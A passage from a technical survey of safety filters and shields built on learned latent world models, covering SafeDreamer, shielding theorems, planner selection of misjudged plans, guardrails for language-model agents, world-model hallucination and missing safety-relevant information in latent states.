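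If $L$ is 1,000, the number of steps in a test episode, a limit of 2 means that the predicted cost over 15 steps must stay below about 0.03, so a single confidently predicted violation rules a sequence out. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero because the cost head outputs small positive numbers even in completely safe states, so a limit of zero might reject every sequence.

The procedure doesn't check the final sequence it draws. If half of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average leads straight into the obstacle. More rounds make this less likely, because the distribution usually settles on one side.

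### Training the policy with a Lagrange multiplier

Planning at every step is too slow for some applications, so another version of SafeDreamer trains the policy on imagined futures and then acts without planning. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J^R$ while keeping the expected cost $J^C$ at or below $b$. The Lagrangian method turns this into

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J^R(\pi) - \lambda\bigl(J^C(\pi) - b\bigr).$$

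The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost is penalized. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Engineers therefore don't have to guess the right penalty in advance, which latent shielding required.

SafeDreamer uses the augmented form. The penalty is $\lambda\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, and the next multiplier is $\lambda + \mu\Delta$, provided that this isn't negative. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and the limit is 2. A predicted cost of 5 gives a penalty of 1.95 and raises $\lambda$ to 0.8. A predicted cost of 1 would lower $\lambda$ to 0.4.

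The constraint limits the average number of violations per episode, so a policy with no violations in nine episodes and 20 in the tenth still meets a limit of 2. After training, no component checks the policy's actions, so a situation the policy handles badly leads directly to a violation.

A third version combines the two approaches. It plans at every step but ranks the safe sequences by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, including the critic's estimate of costs beyond the 15 steps.

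### How well SafeDreamer avoids violations

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer mainly on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In five tasks with camera images, after two million training steps, the version with the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier Lagrangian method based on Dreamer, at 94.3% lower cost. For this comparison, they lowered LAMBDA's cost limit to 2 from the 25 its developers had used.

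They also tested the trained policy in three driving simulators.

| Environment | Agent | Task performance | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | reward 763.1 | 0.04 |
| | Dreamer | reward 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| | Dreamer | reward 32.2 | 56.36 |
| MetaDrive | SafeDreamer | 100% arrivals | 2.2 |
| | PPO with a cost penalty | 72% arrivals | 14.1 |

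The ordinary Dreamer agent ignores cost, so it is a weak baseline for safety. Even so, on the Car-Racing track, where skidding counts as a violation, SafeDreamer removed almost all violations and lost less than 2% of the reward. Its result on MetaDrive is less impressive. The car spent about two steps per trip in a collision or off the road, which hardly matches the "nearly zero" cost that Huang and colleagues claim for Safety-Gymnasium.

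All these costs come from tests after training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent incurs substantial costs while it learns each new task.

Neither planning nor policy training was better in every task. In a task with moving obstacles, the simplest planner earned more reward than the trained policy, perhaps because it made a new prediction of the obstacles' motion at each step. In a box-pushing task, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, a trick that the planners had trouble finding with a limited number of short action sequences.

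Huang and colleagues also ran a planner that used the real simulator instead of a world model. The planner struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles, which they attribute to its short horizon and lack of a cost critic. But it also drew only 150 sequences per round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### Nightmare Dreamer's two policies

SafeDreamer's trained policy has to pursue reward and avoid cost at once. Oseni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nightmare Dreamer*, divide the work between a control policy, which maximises reward, and a safe policy, which minimises cost. Before each action, the agent imagines $H$ steps under the control policy and adds up the predicted costs:

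$$C_{\text{sum}} = \hat c_t + \sum_{i=1}^{H} \hat c_{t+i}.$$

If the sum is above a budget, the safe policy chooses the action. Otherwise the control policy does.

This is close to approximate model-based shielding, but with a single imagined future instead of 512 and no critic for the steps beyond it. The main difference is in the safe policy. Oseni and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that predicts which of the two policies chose an action, and encourage the safe policy to choose actions that the discriminator attributes to the control policy. The safe policy should therefore continue the task when it takes over, instead of just braking. The safe policy's cost penalty uses a Lagrange multiplier. The printed update rule lowers the multiplier when costs exceed the budget, which is presumably a sign error.

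Nightmare Dreamer claims "nearly a 20x improvement in efficiency" in its abstract, but the results compare one million steps of its method with ten million steps of the other methods, a factor of ten. A factor of 20 would require its method to overtake the others within its first 500,000 steps, and the results section gives no figure for this. The conclusion also claims "zero constraint violations", while the results describe the cost as near zero.

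The reported experiments cover one task, in which a point robot or a car must circle without crossing a boundary. None of the comparison methods uses a world model, so the results don't show whether switching between two policies works better than SafeDreamer's single policy. Oseni and colleagues list a comparison with other model-based methods as future work.

### Searching for plans that the classifier misjudges

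Suppose that a safety classifier misses 2% of unsafe plans. If a policy proposes one unsafe plan, it has a 2% chance of passing. If a planner considers 100 unsafe plans and the classifier's errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but it has 100 chances to be wrong when the planner uses it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains more generally that optimisation can amplify a model's errors because it selects the candidates with the best predictions.

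The probability of 0.87 assumes that the classifier's errors on different plans are independent. Similar plans pass through similar latent states, so the classifier will often misclassify them together. If the 100 plans formed ten groups of ten, and the classifier always gave every plan in a group the same label, the probability would fall to 0.18. If it gave all 100 plans the same label, the probability would return to 0.02.

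The planner picks a misjudged plan only if that plan also has the highest reward of those that pass, so the selection problem is worst in tasks where unsafe plans earn more reward than safe ones. Suppose the planner also has 100 safe plans, and the classifier passes all of them. On average, two unsafe plans pass too. If reward is unrelated to safety, the planner picks an unsafe plan about 2% of the time. But if every unsafe plan earns more than every safe one, because the shortest route runs through the hazard, the planner picks an unsafe plan whenever at least one passes, which happens 87% of the time.

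Repeated search can make correlated errors more harmful. If the classifier misjudges a region of unsafe plans as safe, the first round may sample only one of them, but if that plan ranks near the top, the cross-entropy method draws more plans around it in the next round. Policy training can likewise push the policy toward that region over thousands of updates. An agent that keeps learning from new experience can use the resulting violation to correct the classifier, which isn't possible for an agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

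A planner is less likely to favor plans that the safety classifier misjudges if the classifier is kept out of the search. In one experiment from *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, the planner ranks 300 sequences only by how close they come to a goal, and a filter then checks each proposed action and brakes if it rejects one. The classifier's errors don't affect this ranking, although the planner may still favor plans whose results the world model mispredicts. A miss rate measured on random actions also may not hold for the actions that a planner selects.

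### Experiments on the selection problem

The most direct test concerns goals rather than safety. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) ran planners on published latent world models and executed the current plan in the simulator after every round of search. On a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate with DINO-WM peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved earlier.

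The same happened in seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, which lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much of a predicted advantage was real. In the two-room task, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to the simulator at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. By then, the planner was choosing mostly based on model error. They traced the error to the training data, in which the recorded positions changed only half as fast as the images showed. When they retrained the model on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%, which shows that this one systematic error, rather than many independent ones, had caused most of the losses.

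In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) trains agents on recordings of two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and an episode ends at the first violation. A network estimates the distance to the nearest hazard from the latent state, and a plan passes if this distance, minus a safety margin, shrinks by no more than 5% per step. Two of the planners draw 65,536 sequences in each of six rounds. A third starts from a much smaller sample and improves the plan using the model's gradients.

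Younger found that, with margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93–98% of each planner's violations followed a plan that had failed the check. The planners had found no acceptable plan and, without a backup policy, carried out an unacceptable one. This suggests that selection was not the main cause of failure at these margins, because most violations would then have followed plans that had passed. In the main comparison, 21% of episodes with the gradient-based planner ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of the other planners. This difference could be due to chance.

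The margin probably matters here. In the easier task with no margin, the gradient-based planner found a passing plan on 97% of steps, yet 57% of episodes ended in a violation. With a margin of 0.5 metres, 7% did. One would expect this if the planner stays close to the limit of what the network allows, where a small error is enough to cause a violation, although the 3% of steps with no passing plan could account for some of the violations. In the harder task, violations rose from 13% with a margin of 0.2 metres to 43% with the largest margin, 0.5 metres, as the planner more often found no acceptable plan.

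Unlike Tian and colleagues, Younger didn't vary the amount of search while holding everything else fixed. Repeating Tian and colleagues' experiment with a safety classifier in place of a goal would measure the selection problem directly.

### Language-model agents

Agents built on large language models act by calling software tools, for example to move files or send messages. Some recent guardrails predict the consequences of these actions before the agent takes them, but most don't use latent states. In *SafePred* (2026), a language model serves as the world model. Guided by a written safety policy, it describes an action's likely consequences and risks in text, and the agent uses this description to revise its plan.

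*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) labels latent states. A frozen language model converts the text of the agent's observations and actions into vectors, and a recurrent state-space model similar to Dreamer's predicts the next latent state. One classifier estimates whether the proposed action is immediately hazardous, and another estimates whether the agent is drifting towards a later hazard. DreamGuard can stop the action but doesn't propose a safer one.

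On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard stopped 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages match 26 of 27 and 1 of 27, so the test set may have been very small. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74–77% of unsafe runs, with false alarms in 10–29% of safe ones. On one of these, false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4% when Lin and colleagues classified the current latent state instead of the predicted next one. A DreamGuard check took about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred needed at least seven seconds.

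Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four language models with predicted risk labels and text explanations, used either as advice or as a veto. When the agent could consult the predictions but ignore them, adherence to safety rules in office-style tasks rose for two models and fell for the other two. When a predicted violation blocked the action, adherence rose for all four, by 3 to 10 points. But in simulated household tasks, the veto reduced the share of tasks that three of the four models completed with confirmed safety. It also multiplied the number of tokens, the units of text that the models process, by about six in the office tasks and three in the household tasks.

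Some of the safety gains persisted even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions. A warning may therefore make an agent safer by making it reconsider, even if the warning is wrong.

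## How model error becomes a wrong safety verdict

Suppose that a safety filter lets a robot lift an open bag of sweets, and the sweets spill. The mistake can have four sources:

- A wrong label. An annotator may have marked earlier spills as safe because the sweets had rolled out of the camera's view, so the classifier learned to accept such spills.
- A latent state that lacks the relevant fact. If it doesn't record whether the bag is open or sealed, an open bag and a sealed one can share the same latent state. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out, the filter then has to give both the same decision.
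- Wrong predicted dynamics. The world model may recognise the open bag but predict that the sweets will stay inside.
- A classifier that misjudges a predicted state. The world model may predict the spill correctly, but the classifier marks the predicted latent state as safe.

Each source of error needs its own remedy. Careful annotation can correct a wrong label but can't restore a fact the encoder has discarded. More recordings of bags in motion can improve the predicted dynamics, but they won't show what is inside an opaque bag.

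A recording of the spill helps engineers find the source of the wrong verdict. They can first check the label, then run the classifier on the latent state that the encoder computes from the image of the spilled sweets. If the classifier marks this state as safe, the error occurs even without prediction. If it marks the state as unsafe, they can start the world model a few steps before the spill, give it the recorded actions, and classify the latent state it predicts. If the classifier marks the predicted state as safe, this suggests that the dynamics are wrong or that the classifier fails on predictions. When the outcome is random, one recording isn't enough to identify the source, because even a correct model may have predicted a spill in only half of its imagined futures.

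### Why accuracy on recorded frames isn't enough

A test on recorded frames measures the classifier's errors on encoded latent states, not on the predicted states it receives in an imagined future. Nakamura and colleagues train their classifier only on encoded observations and then apply it to predicted states when they compute the safety value. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* also trains its classifier on encoder outputs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* trains its filter by starting from recorded five-step segments and continuing for up to 16 steps without observations.

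A classifier can be perfect on encoded states and still fail on predicted ones. Suppose a sharp pull spills the sweets half the time, and one number in the latent state is 2 when the sweets are in the bag and −1 when they are on the table. The classifier marks negative numbers as unsafe, so it is right about every real image. Now suppose the world model always makes a single prediction and its training minimises the mean squared error, as it does for the DINO-WM model on Nakamura and colleagues' robot. The best prediction by this measure is the average of the two outcomes, 0.5, which the classifier marks as safe. No real image has the value 0.5, so no test on real images would reveal the problem. If the two values were 1 and −2, the average would be −0.5, and the classifier would mark every sharp pull as unsafe.

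A model that samples its predictions, like Dreamer's, can avoid this averaging by predicting a spill in some futures and no spill in others. But its predictions can still drift from encoded states over many steps.

Engineers could measure how quickly the verdicts get worse as the model predicts further ahead. They would encode an observation at time $t$, predict $k$ steps ahead using the recorded actions, classify the prediction, and compare the verdict with the recorded label at time $t+k$, repeating this for every $k$ up to the horizon. The measured errors would come from both the dynamics and the classifier, as they do in use.

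Nakamura and colleagues' test with the simulated car doesn't separate the world model's errors from the classifier's. They compared the latent filter with one that received the true state, and attributed any loss of accuracy to the learned world model. But the classifier was learned jointly with that model, so it could also have been responsible.

### How accurate the world model has to be

Goodall and Belardinelli derive conditions under which approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) estimates risk correctly. Let $\mu$ be the true probability that the next $n$ steps contain no violation if the agent follows a given policy, and let $\tilde\mu$ be the share of $m$ sampled futures that are safe.

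Their first theorem assumes that the futures come from the true dynamics. The estimate $\tilde\mu$ is then within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$m \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value. AMBS uses $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and $m = 512$, which gives

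$$\delta = 2e^{-2 \cdot 512 \cdot 0.09^2} \approx 0.0005,$$

or a confidence of more than 99.9%.

The second theorem replaces the true dynamics with a learned model. It measures the model's error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is 0.003 and the model predicts a 1% chance of a crash at the next step, the true chance is between 0.7% and 1.3%. The theorem requires that in every state the distance between the true and the predicted next-state distributions is at most

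$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} = \frac{0.09}{30} = 0.003.$$

It also requires four times as many samples,

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

because it reserves half of the permitted error for the model and leaves only half for sampling. With 512 samples, $\delta$ is now $2e^{-512 \cdot 0.09^2/2} \approx 0.25$, so the confidence falls to about 75%. A confidence of 99% would take 1,309 samples.

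The theorem is too optimistic as stated. Its proof assumes that a per-step error of $\alpha$ can shift the probability of a safe future by at most $\alpha n/2$, or 0.045 with these settings. Take an environment in which violations never happen, and a model that wrongly predicts a 0.003 chance of one at each step. This model meets the theorem's condition, but its predicted chance of a violation over 30 steps is

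$$1 - 0.997^{30} \approx 0.086,$$

almost twice the supposed maximum. With 512 samples, the estimate would be wrong by more than 0.09 about 35% of the time, although the theorem allows at most about 25%. The proof goes wrong by comparing how often the two systems are in each state on average, while a single violation at any step makes the whole future unsafe. Halving the permitted per-step error to 0.0015 repairs the argument and restores the confidence of 75%.

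The 75% figure makes sampling look like more of a problem than it is, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible risk and is loose when the risk is small. AMBS accepts an action only if at most 5 of the 512 sampled futures are unsafe. If the world model generated unsafe futures for an action 5.5% of the time, the chance of seeing so few would be less than one in ten million. For an accepted action, the main uncertainty is therefore whether the model and the labels are right.

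### Can a learned model be that accurate?

Goodall and Belardinelli call their condition quite strong because it applies to every state, and suggest that the model may only need to be accurate in the states that matter for safety. Even in those states, an error of 0.003 is very small.

Their third theorem shows how much data could guarantee it in a simple case, where the agent observes the state exactly and estimates each transition probability by counting. If $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions, the agent must try each relevant action in a state at least

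$$\frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times. In a grid world, $|S|$ can be replaced by 4, the number of possible next states. With four actions, $\alpha = 0.003$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 11.5 million tries of each action in each square. In the Atari experiments, AMBS trained for 10 million steps in total. The formula gives an amount of data that is sufficient, and a real model may need far less, especially if it can apply what it learned in one state to another.

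In a follow-up paper, Goodall and Belardinelli extend the sampling bounds to continuous states and actions using Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. To guarantee a distance of 0.003 this way, $D$ would have to be below about 0.00002 nats. Dreamer's training stops reducing the divergence between its predicted and encoded latent states once it falls below 1 nat, at which point Pinsker's inequality guarantees only a distance below 0.71. The actual distance may be much smaller, but the training objective doesn't push it towards the level the theorem requires.

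Total variation can also be a poor measure of danger. If a car will stop exactly 10 metres from a wall and the model predicts exactly 10.01 metres, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so total variation is 1, its maximum, even though the error makes no difference to safety. A useful model could therefore fail the theorem's condition badly. AMBS reduced violations in all five Atari games, probably with a world model that fell far short of the condition, so those results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

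The theorem also assumes that the shield samples all 30 steps. AMBS samples only 15 and relies on its safety critics for the rest. Goodall and Belardinelli say the longer horizon depends on accurate critics, but the theorem doesn't bound the critics' errors.

### Adding the classifier's errors

The theorem replaces only the transition probabilities with learned ones. The approximate environment keeps the true labelling function $L$, so every predicted state receives the correct label. A real shield has to use a learned classifier or cost head, whose errors add to those the theorem covers.

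An elementary rule, the union bound, shows how much these errors can matter. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the predicted states at each step, the probability of at least one wrong label in a 30-step future is at most

$$30 \times 0.01 = 0.30.$$

A future gets the right verdict if none of its labels is wrong. With 30 labels per future and a 1% error rate per label, classifier errors can therefore shift the estimated probability of safety by up to 30 percentage points. The shift reaches 30 points only if no future contains more than one error and every error changes the verdict. If the errors are independent and all the futures are safe, the classifier raises a false alarm in $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or about 26%, of them. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of futures, the shift is one point.

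AMBS requires 99% of the futures to be safe, so false alarms in 26% of them would block practically every action. A classifier with a 1% error rate could also miss every violation. If 30% of the 30-step futures contain a one-step violation, only 1% of all predicted states are violations, and the classifier could miss all of them without exceeding its error rate. Engineers therefore need separate error rates for safe and unsafe states.

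A bound for the complete check has to include both kinds of error. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the classifier mislabels a predicted state at a given step. Then

$$|\tilde\mu - \mu| \leq n\alpha + n\beta + \text{sampling error}.$$

If half of the permitted error of 0.09 is reserved for sampling, as in the second theorem, $\alpha + \beta$ must be at most 0.0015. Even if the world model's dynamics were perfect, the classifier could then mislabel at most 3 in 2,000 predicted states.

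### What changes when the agent can't observe the state

The theorems above treat the environment's state as something that the agent observes. In most of the experiments, it receives only images and summarises what it has observed in a latent state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this summary a belief state, $b$. Their fourth theorem relates errors about the next belief state, $b'$, to errors about the next real state, $s'$:

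$$D\bigl(\mathcal{T}(s' \mid b),\ \widehat{\mathcal{T}}(s' \mid b)\bigr) \leq D\bigl(\mathcal{T}(b' \mid b),\ \widehat{\mathcal{T}}(b' \mid b)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the true dynamics, $\widehat{\mathcal{T}}$ is the learned dynamics, and $D$ is the total variation distance or a similar measure. The theorem means that if a model's error in predicting the next latent state is at most 0.003, so is its error in predicting the next real state. Since a Dreamer agent learns to predict its own latent states, the theorem gives a reason to expect that training also improves its predictions about the real environment. Goodall and Belardinelli claim only this much, and they use Dreamer in the hope that the error will be small enough for their earlier results to apply.

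The theorem assumes that the latent state retains everything the agent's history reveals about the real state:

$$p(s_t \mid \text{all past observations and actions}) = p(s_t \mid b_t).$$

This assumption would fail if the latent state included a car's position but not its speed. The model might then predict the next latent state as well as possible and still be wrong about whether the car can stop.

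The proof also assumes that a predicted latent state represents the same real situations as an identical encoded one. In the example with the sweets, the average value of 0.5 represents no real situation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the dynamics, so the classifier can still mislabel the latent state.

### Errors in both directions

A wrong world model can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately produced an overcautious filter by training the world model for their simulated car on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to avoid the obstacle.

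For example, the car may be about to clip the right-hand edge of the one-metre-wide obstacle by 10 centimetres. A slight right turn would avoid it, but a car that could only turn left would have to get around the other 90 centimetres. If there isn't enough room for that, the filter treats the state as doomed even though a real car could easily escape.

The gap in the data caused false alarms because the missing action was a way to escape. A gap that hides a hazard causes missed alarms instead. Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie* that an optimistic world model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, and the safety value learned from it then delays intervention.

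The cliff example shows why optimistic errors are worse. With the car at a speed of 5, the filter intervenes once the edge is less than 15 units away. If the real brakes are worn and reduce the speed by only 0.5 per step instead of 1, the car needs 22.5 units to stop and goes over the edge, even though the filter worked as designed. If instead the model assumes worn brakes and the real ones are good, the filter intervenes at 27.5 units and the car merely stops too early.

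Optimistic errors also happen more easily, because the safety value depends on the best available action. One wrongly favourable prediction can make a doomed state look safe, whereas a safe state looks doomed only if the model is wrong about every action that would avoid the violation. The filter without right turns could mistake safe states for doomed ones because a single gap in the data removed a whole class of escapes.

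### Hallucination in world models

Researchers call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but doesn't match how the environment behaves. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) investigates where such errors occur and whether better data can reduce them.

Hansen and Wang built a dataset called MMBench2 with 65,600 recordings, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks such as walking, handling objects, navigating a maze and playing arcade games. The recordings include expert play, random actions, deliberately disturbed expert play and human play. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten to test it on tasks it hadn't seen. The model follows the design of Dreamer 4, a later Dreamer agent. They trained its encoder and decoder first, and then the network that predicts the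 next latent state.

Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of hallucination, and each could mislead a shield in its own way:

- In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current image. Given a new maze, the model may show the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. A shield would check for collisions with the wrong walls.
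- In an action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. A shield would then give braking and accelerating nearly the same verdict.
- In a scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during the imagined future. In the game *Pong*, a ball that has left the field may jump back into play. A violation could vanish in the same way.

Hansen and Wang then tested three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes it again and measures how much the latent state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction still changes during the last stages of its computation. The third repeats a prediction with different random noise and measures how much the results differ. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three.

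On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each of the three signals had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the accuracy of the predicted images. Hansen and Wang also tested how well the signals identify two kinds of failure. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a case with the failure gets a higher score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

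| Signal | Model ignores actions | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Change after decoding and encoding | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during the computation | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Disagreement between random draws | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals clearly help identify a model that ignores actions. For diverging scenes, however, the amount of motion alone does almost as well as the best signal and slightly better than one of the three. Hansen and Wang aggregated these scores by task, so the scores may mostly reflect which tasks are difficult for the model, whereas a shield has to detect the moments when the model is wrong.

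Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue", caused by too little training data for some situations and actions. Their training experiments support this. The 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 with the least only 0.7%, so Hansen and Wang continued training with an equal share for each task. They measured sensitivity to actions by shuffling the actions and dividing the new prediction error by the original one. A ratio near 1 means that the model ignores actions. The ratio rose by 0.27 when they trained the prediction network on the balanced data, but by only 0.02 when they trained it for just as long on the original mix. The improvement therefore came from balancing the data rather than from additional training.

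The AUROC results fit the explanation less well. The number of frames for a task barely predicts whether the model will fail on it. This may be because it is a crude measure of coverage, since a varied game needs more data than a simple pendulum.

The encoder failed badly on the ten new tasks, which were outside its training data. The mean squared error of the reconstructed images was more than a hundred times larger than on familiar tasks. Hansen and Wang then trained the model further on 50 recordings per new task and compared ways of collecting them. In the "curiosity" version, the agent looked for situations in which the first warning signal was high. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted images in decibels, compared with repeating the last real frame, and the score of an agent that used the model for planning. Random actions scored 0.118.

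| Additional data | Accuracy of predicted images | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert play | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

These gains required retraining the encoder and decoder as well. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the prediction network on the recordings of random actions, accuracy stayed at −11.3 decibels, because that network can't recover what the encoder has misrepresented.

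More accurate images didn't always make the model more useful. Training on random actions improved the predicted images by about 15 decibels, but the task score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a shield's world model by how realistic its predictions look. The study has no safety labels, so it doesn't show how often a hallucination would change a verdict from unsafe to safe. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether their findings apply to larger models or real robots.

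A small error in the image can change the verdict. *MEND* (2026) divides the latent state into patches of the scene and finds that hallucinations are local and become more concentrated as they grow. A prediction can therefore be accurate almost everywhere and wrong in the one patch that contains the hazard.

*MEND* also defines hallucination more strictly, by whether the environment's true dynamics allow the prediction instead of by how closely it matches one recording. In a random environment, this avoids penalizing a model for predicting a possible future that differs from the recorded one. But a shield also needs the right probabilities. If a movement spills the sweets 30% of the time and the model predicts a spill in only 1% of its futures, all of those futures are possible, but the shield will still accept a dangerous action.

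## When the latent state leaves out what safety depends on

If the latent state lacks a fact that determines whether an action is safe, no filter that relies on it can always be right. The argument has four steps:

1. A latent safety filter bases its decision on the latent state $x$ and the proposed action $a$, and on nothing else.
2. The encoder gives two different situations, $s$ and $s'$, the same latent state.
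3. The filter therefore makes the same decision about $a$ in both.
4. If $a$ is safe in $s$ but leads to a violation in $s'$, the decision is wrong in one of them.

When an open bag of sweets and a sealed one share a latent state, refusing to lift the bag is a false alarm if it is sealed, and allowing the lift is a missed hazard if it is open. Deciding at random doesn't help, because a filter that refuses with probability $p$ is wrong about the sealed bag with probability $p$ and about the open bag with probability $1-p$, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other.

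Mootz, Amani and Akhavian note in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that the argument covers every check that uses only the latent state and the action, including safety values, barrier functions and monitors of the model's error. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give the example of a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay on its track. Their encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Without friction, these depend on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position, so a model can predict them perfectly. In two runs with identical latent states throughout, the cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and off the other end after 1.8 seconds. The prediction errors were also identical, so they gave no warning.

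The second step is the one engineers can do something about. *Towards Safe World Models* says that a latent state has to preserve only the distinctions on which the safety-relevant consequences of actions depend. For example, it can leave out the colour of the tablecloth but must keep whether the bag is open.

Two situations that differ in a fact safety depends on can share a latent state for two reasons. The encoder may have discarded a difference between the sensor recordings, in which case a new encoder can recover the fact. Or the sensors may have recorded the same thing in both situations, in which case any encoder would give both the same output. The robot then needs another sensor, or an earlier observation that reveals the fact and a memory that retains it.

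### When the camera can't show the danger

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy built two cooking tasks in which a colour camera misses something important. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the observations don't show whether a violation is happening now, from a prediction gap, where the observations show a violation once it happens but aren't enough to predict it reliably.

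In the first task, which has an estimation gap, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax exceed 72°C. An infrared camera shows the temperature, while a colour camera shows at most that some wax has melted. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on both cameras and another on the colour camera alone, using 180 recordings, and built a latent safety filter on each. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. The filter with both cameras did so in all 20 trials, but the one with only the colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20.

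In the second task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty, and spilling more than five grains counts as a violation. This task has a prediction gap because the camera clearly shows spilled rice but not whether the bottle contains any. A touch sensor on the robot's finger provides a clue about whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model without touch assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch did so for only one.

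A missing fact can also lead the safety policy towards the danger. Kim and colleagues simulated a vehicle that heats up while on a hot area of the floor. In the colour images, damage from overheating appears only after the vehicle leaves that area. The safety policy trained on these images learned to stop on the hot area, where the vehicle overheated but showed no damage. The labels were correct, since they came from the vehicle's true temperature. But the policy was trained to avoid latent states that the classifier marked unsafe, and it avoided them by staying on the hot area.

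### Measuring what an observation reveals

To diagnose such gaps before the robot acts, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty after it. A score of 0 means that the observation gives no information about the label, and 1 means that it determines the label. Kim and colleagues get the estimate from a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output for each sensor.

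| Measure | Wax, colour camera | Wax, infrared | Rice, colour camera | Rice, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 97% | 99% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63% | 98% | 99% | 69% |

The colour camera is inadequate for the wax task, although its plain accuracy looks acceptable. The problem is visible in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe examples, and is clearest in the information measure.

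The measure gives only a lower bound. A low score can mean that the sensor didn't record the fact, that the encoder discarded it, or that a linear classifier can't extract it. The first explanation is plausible for the wax task, which was designed that way, but an engineer couldn't tell from the score alone whether to buy a sensor or train a new encoder.

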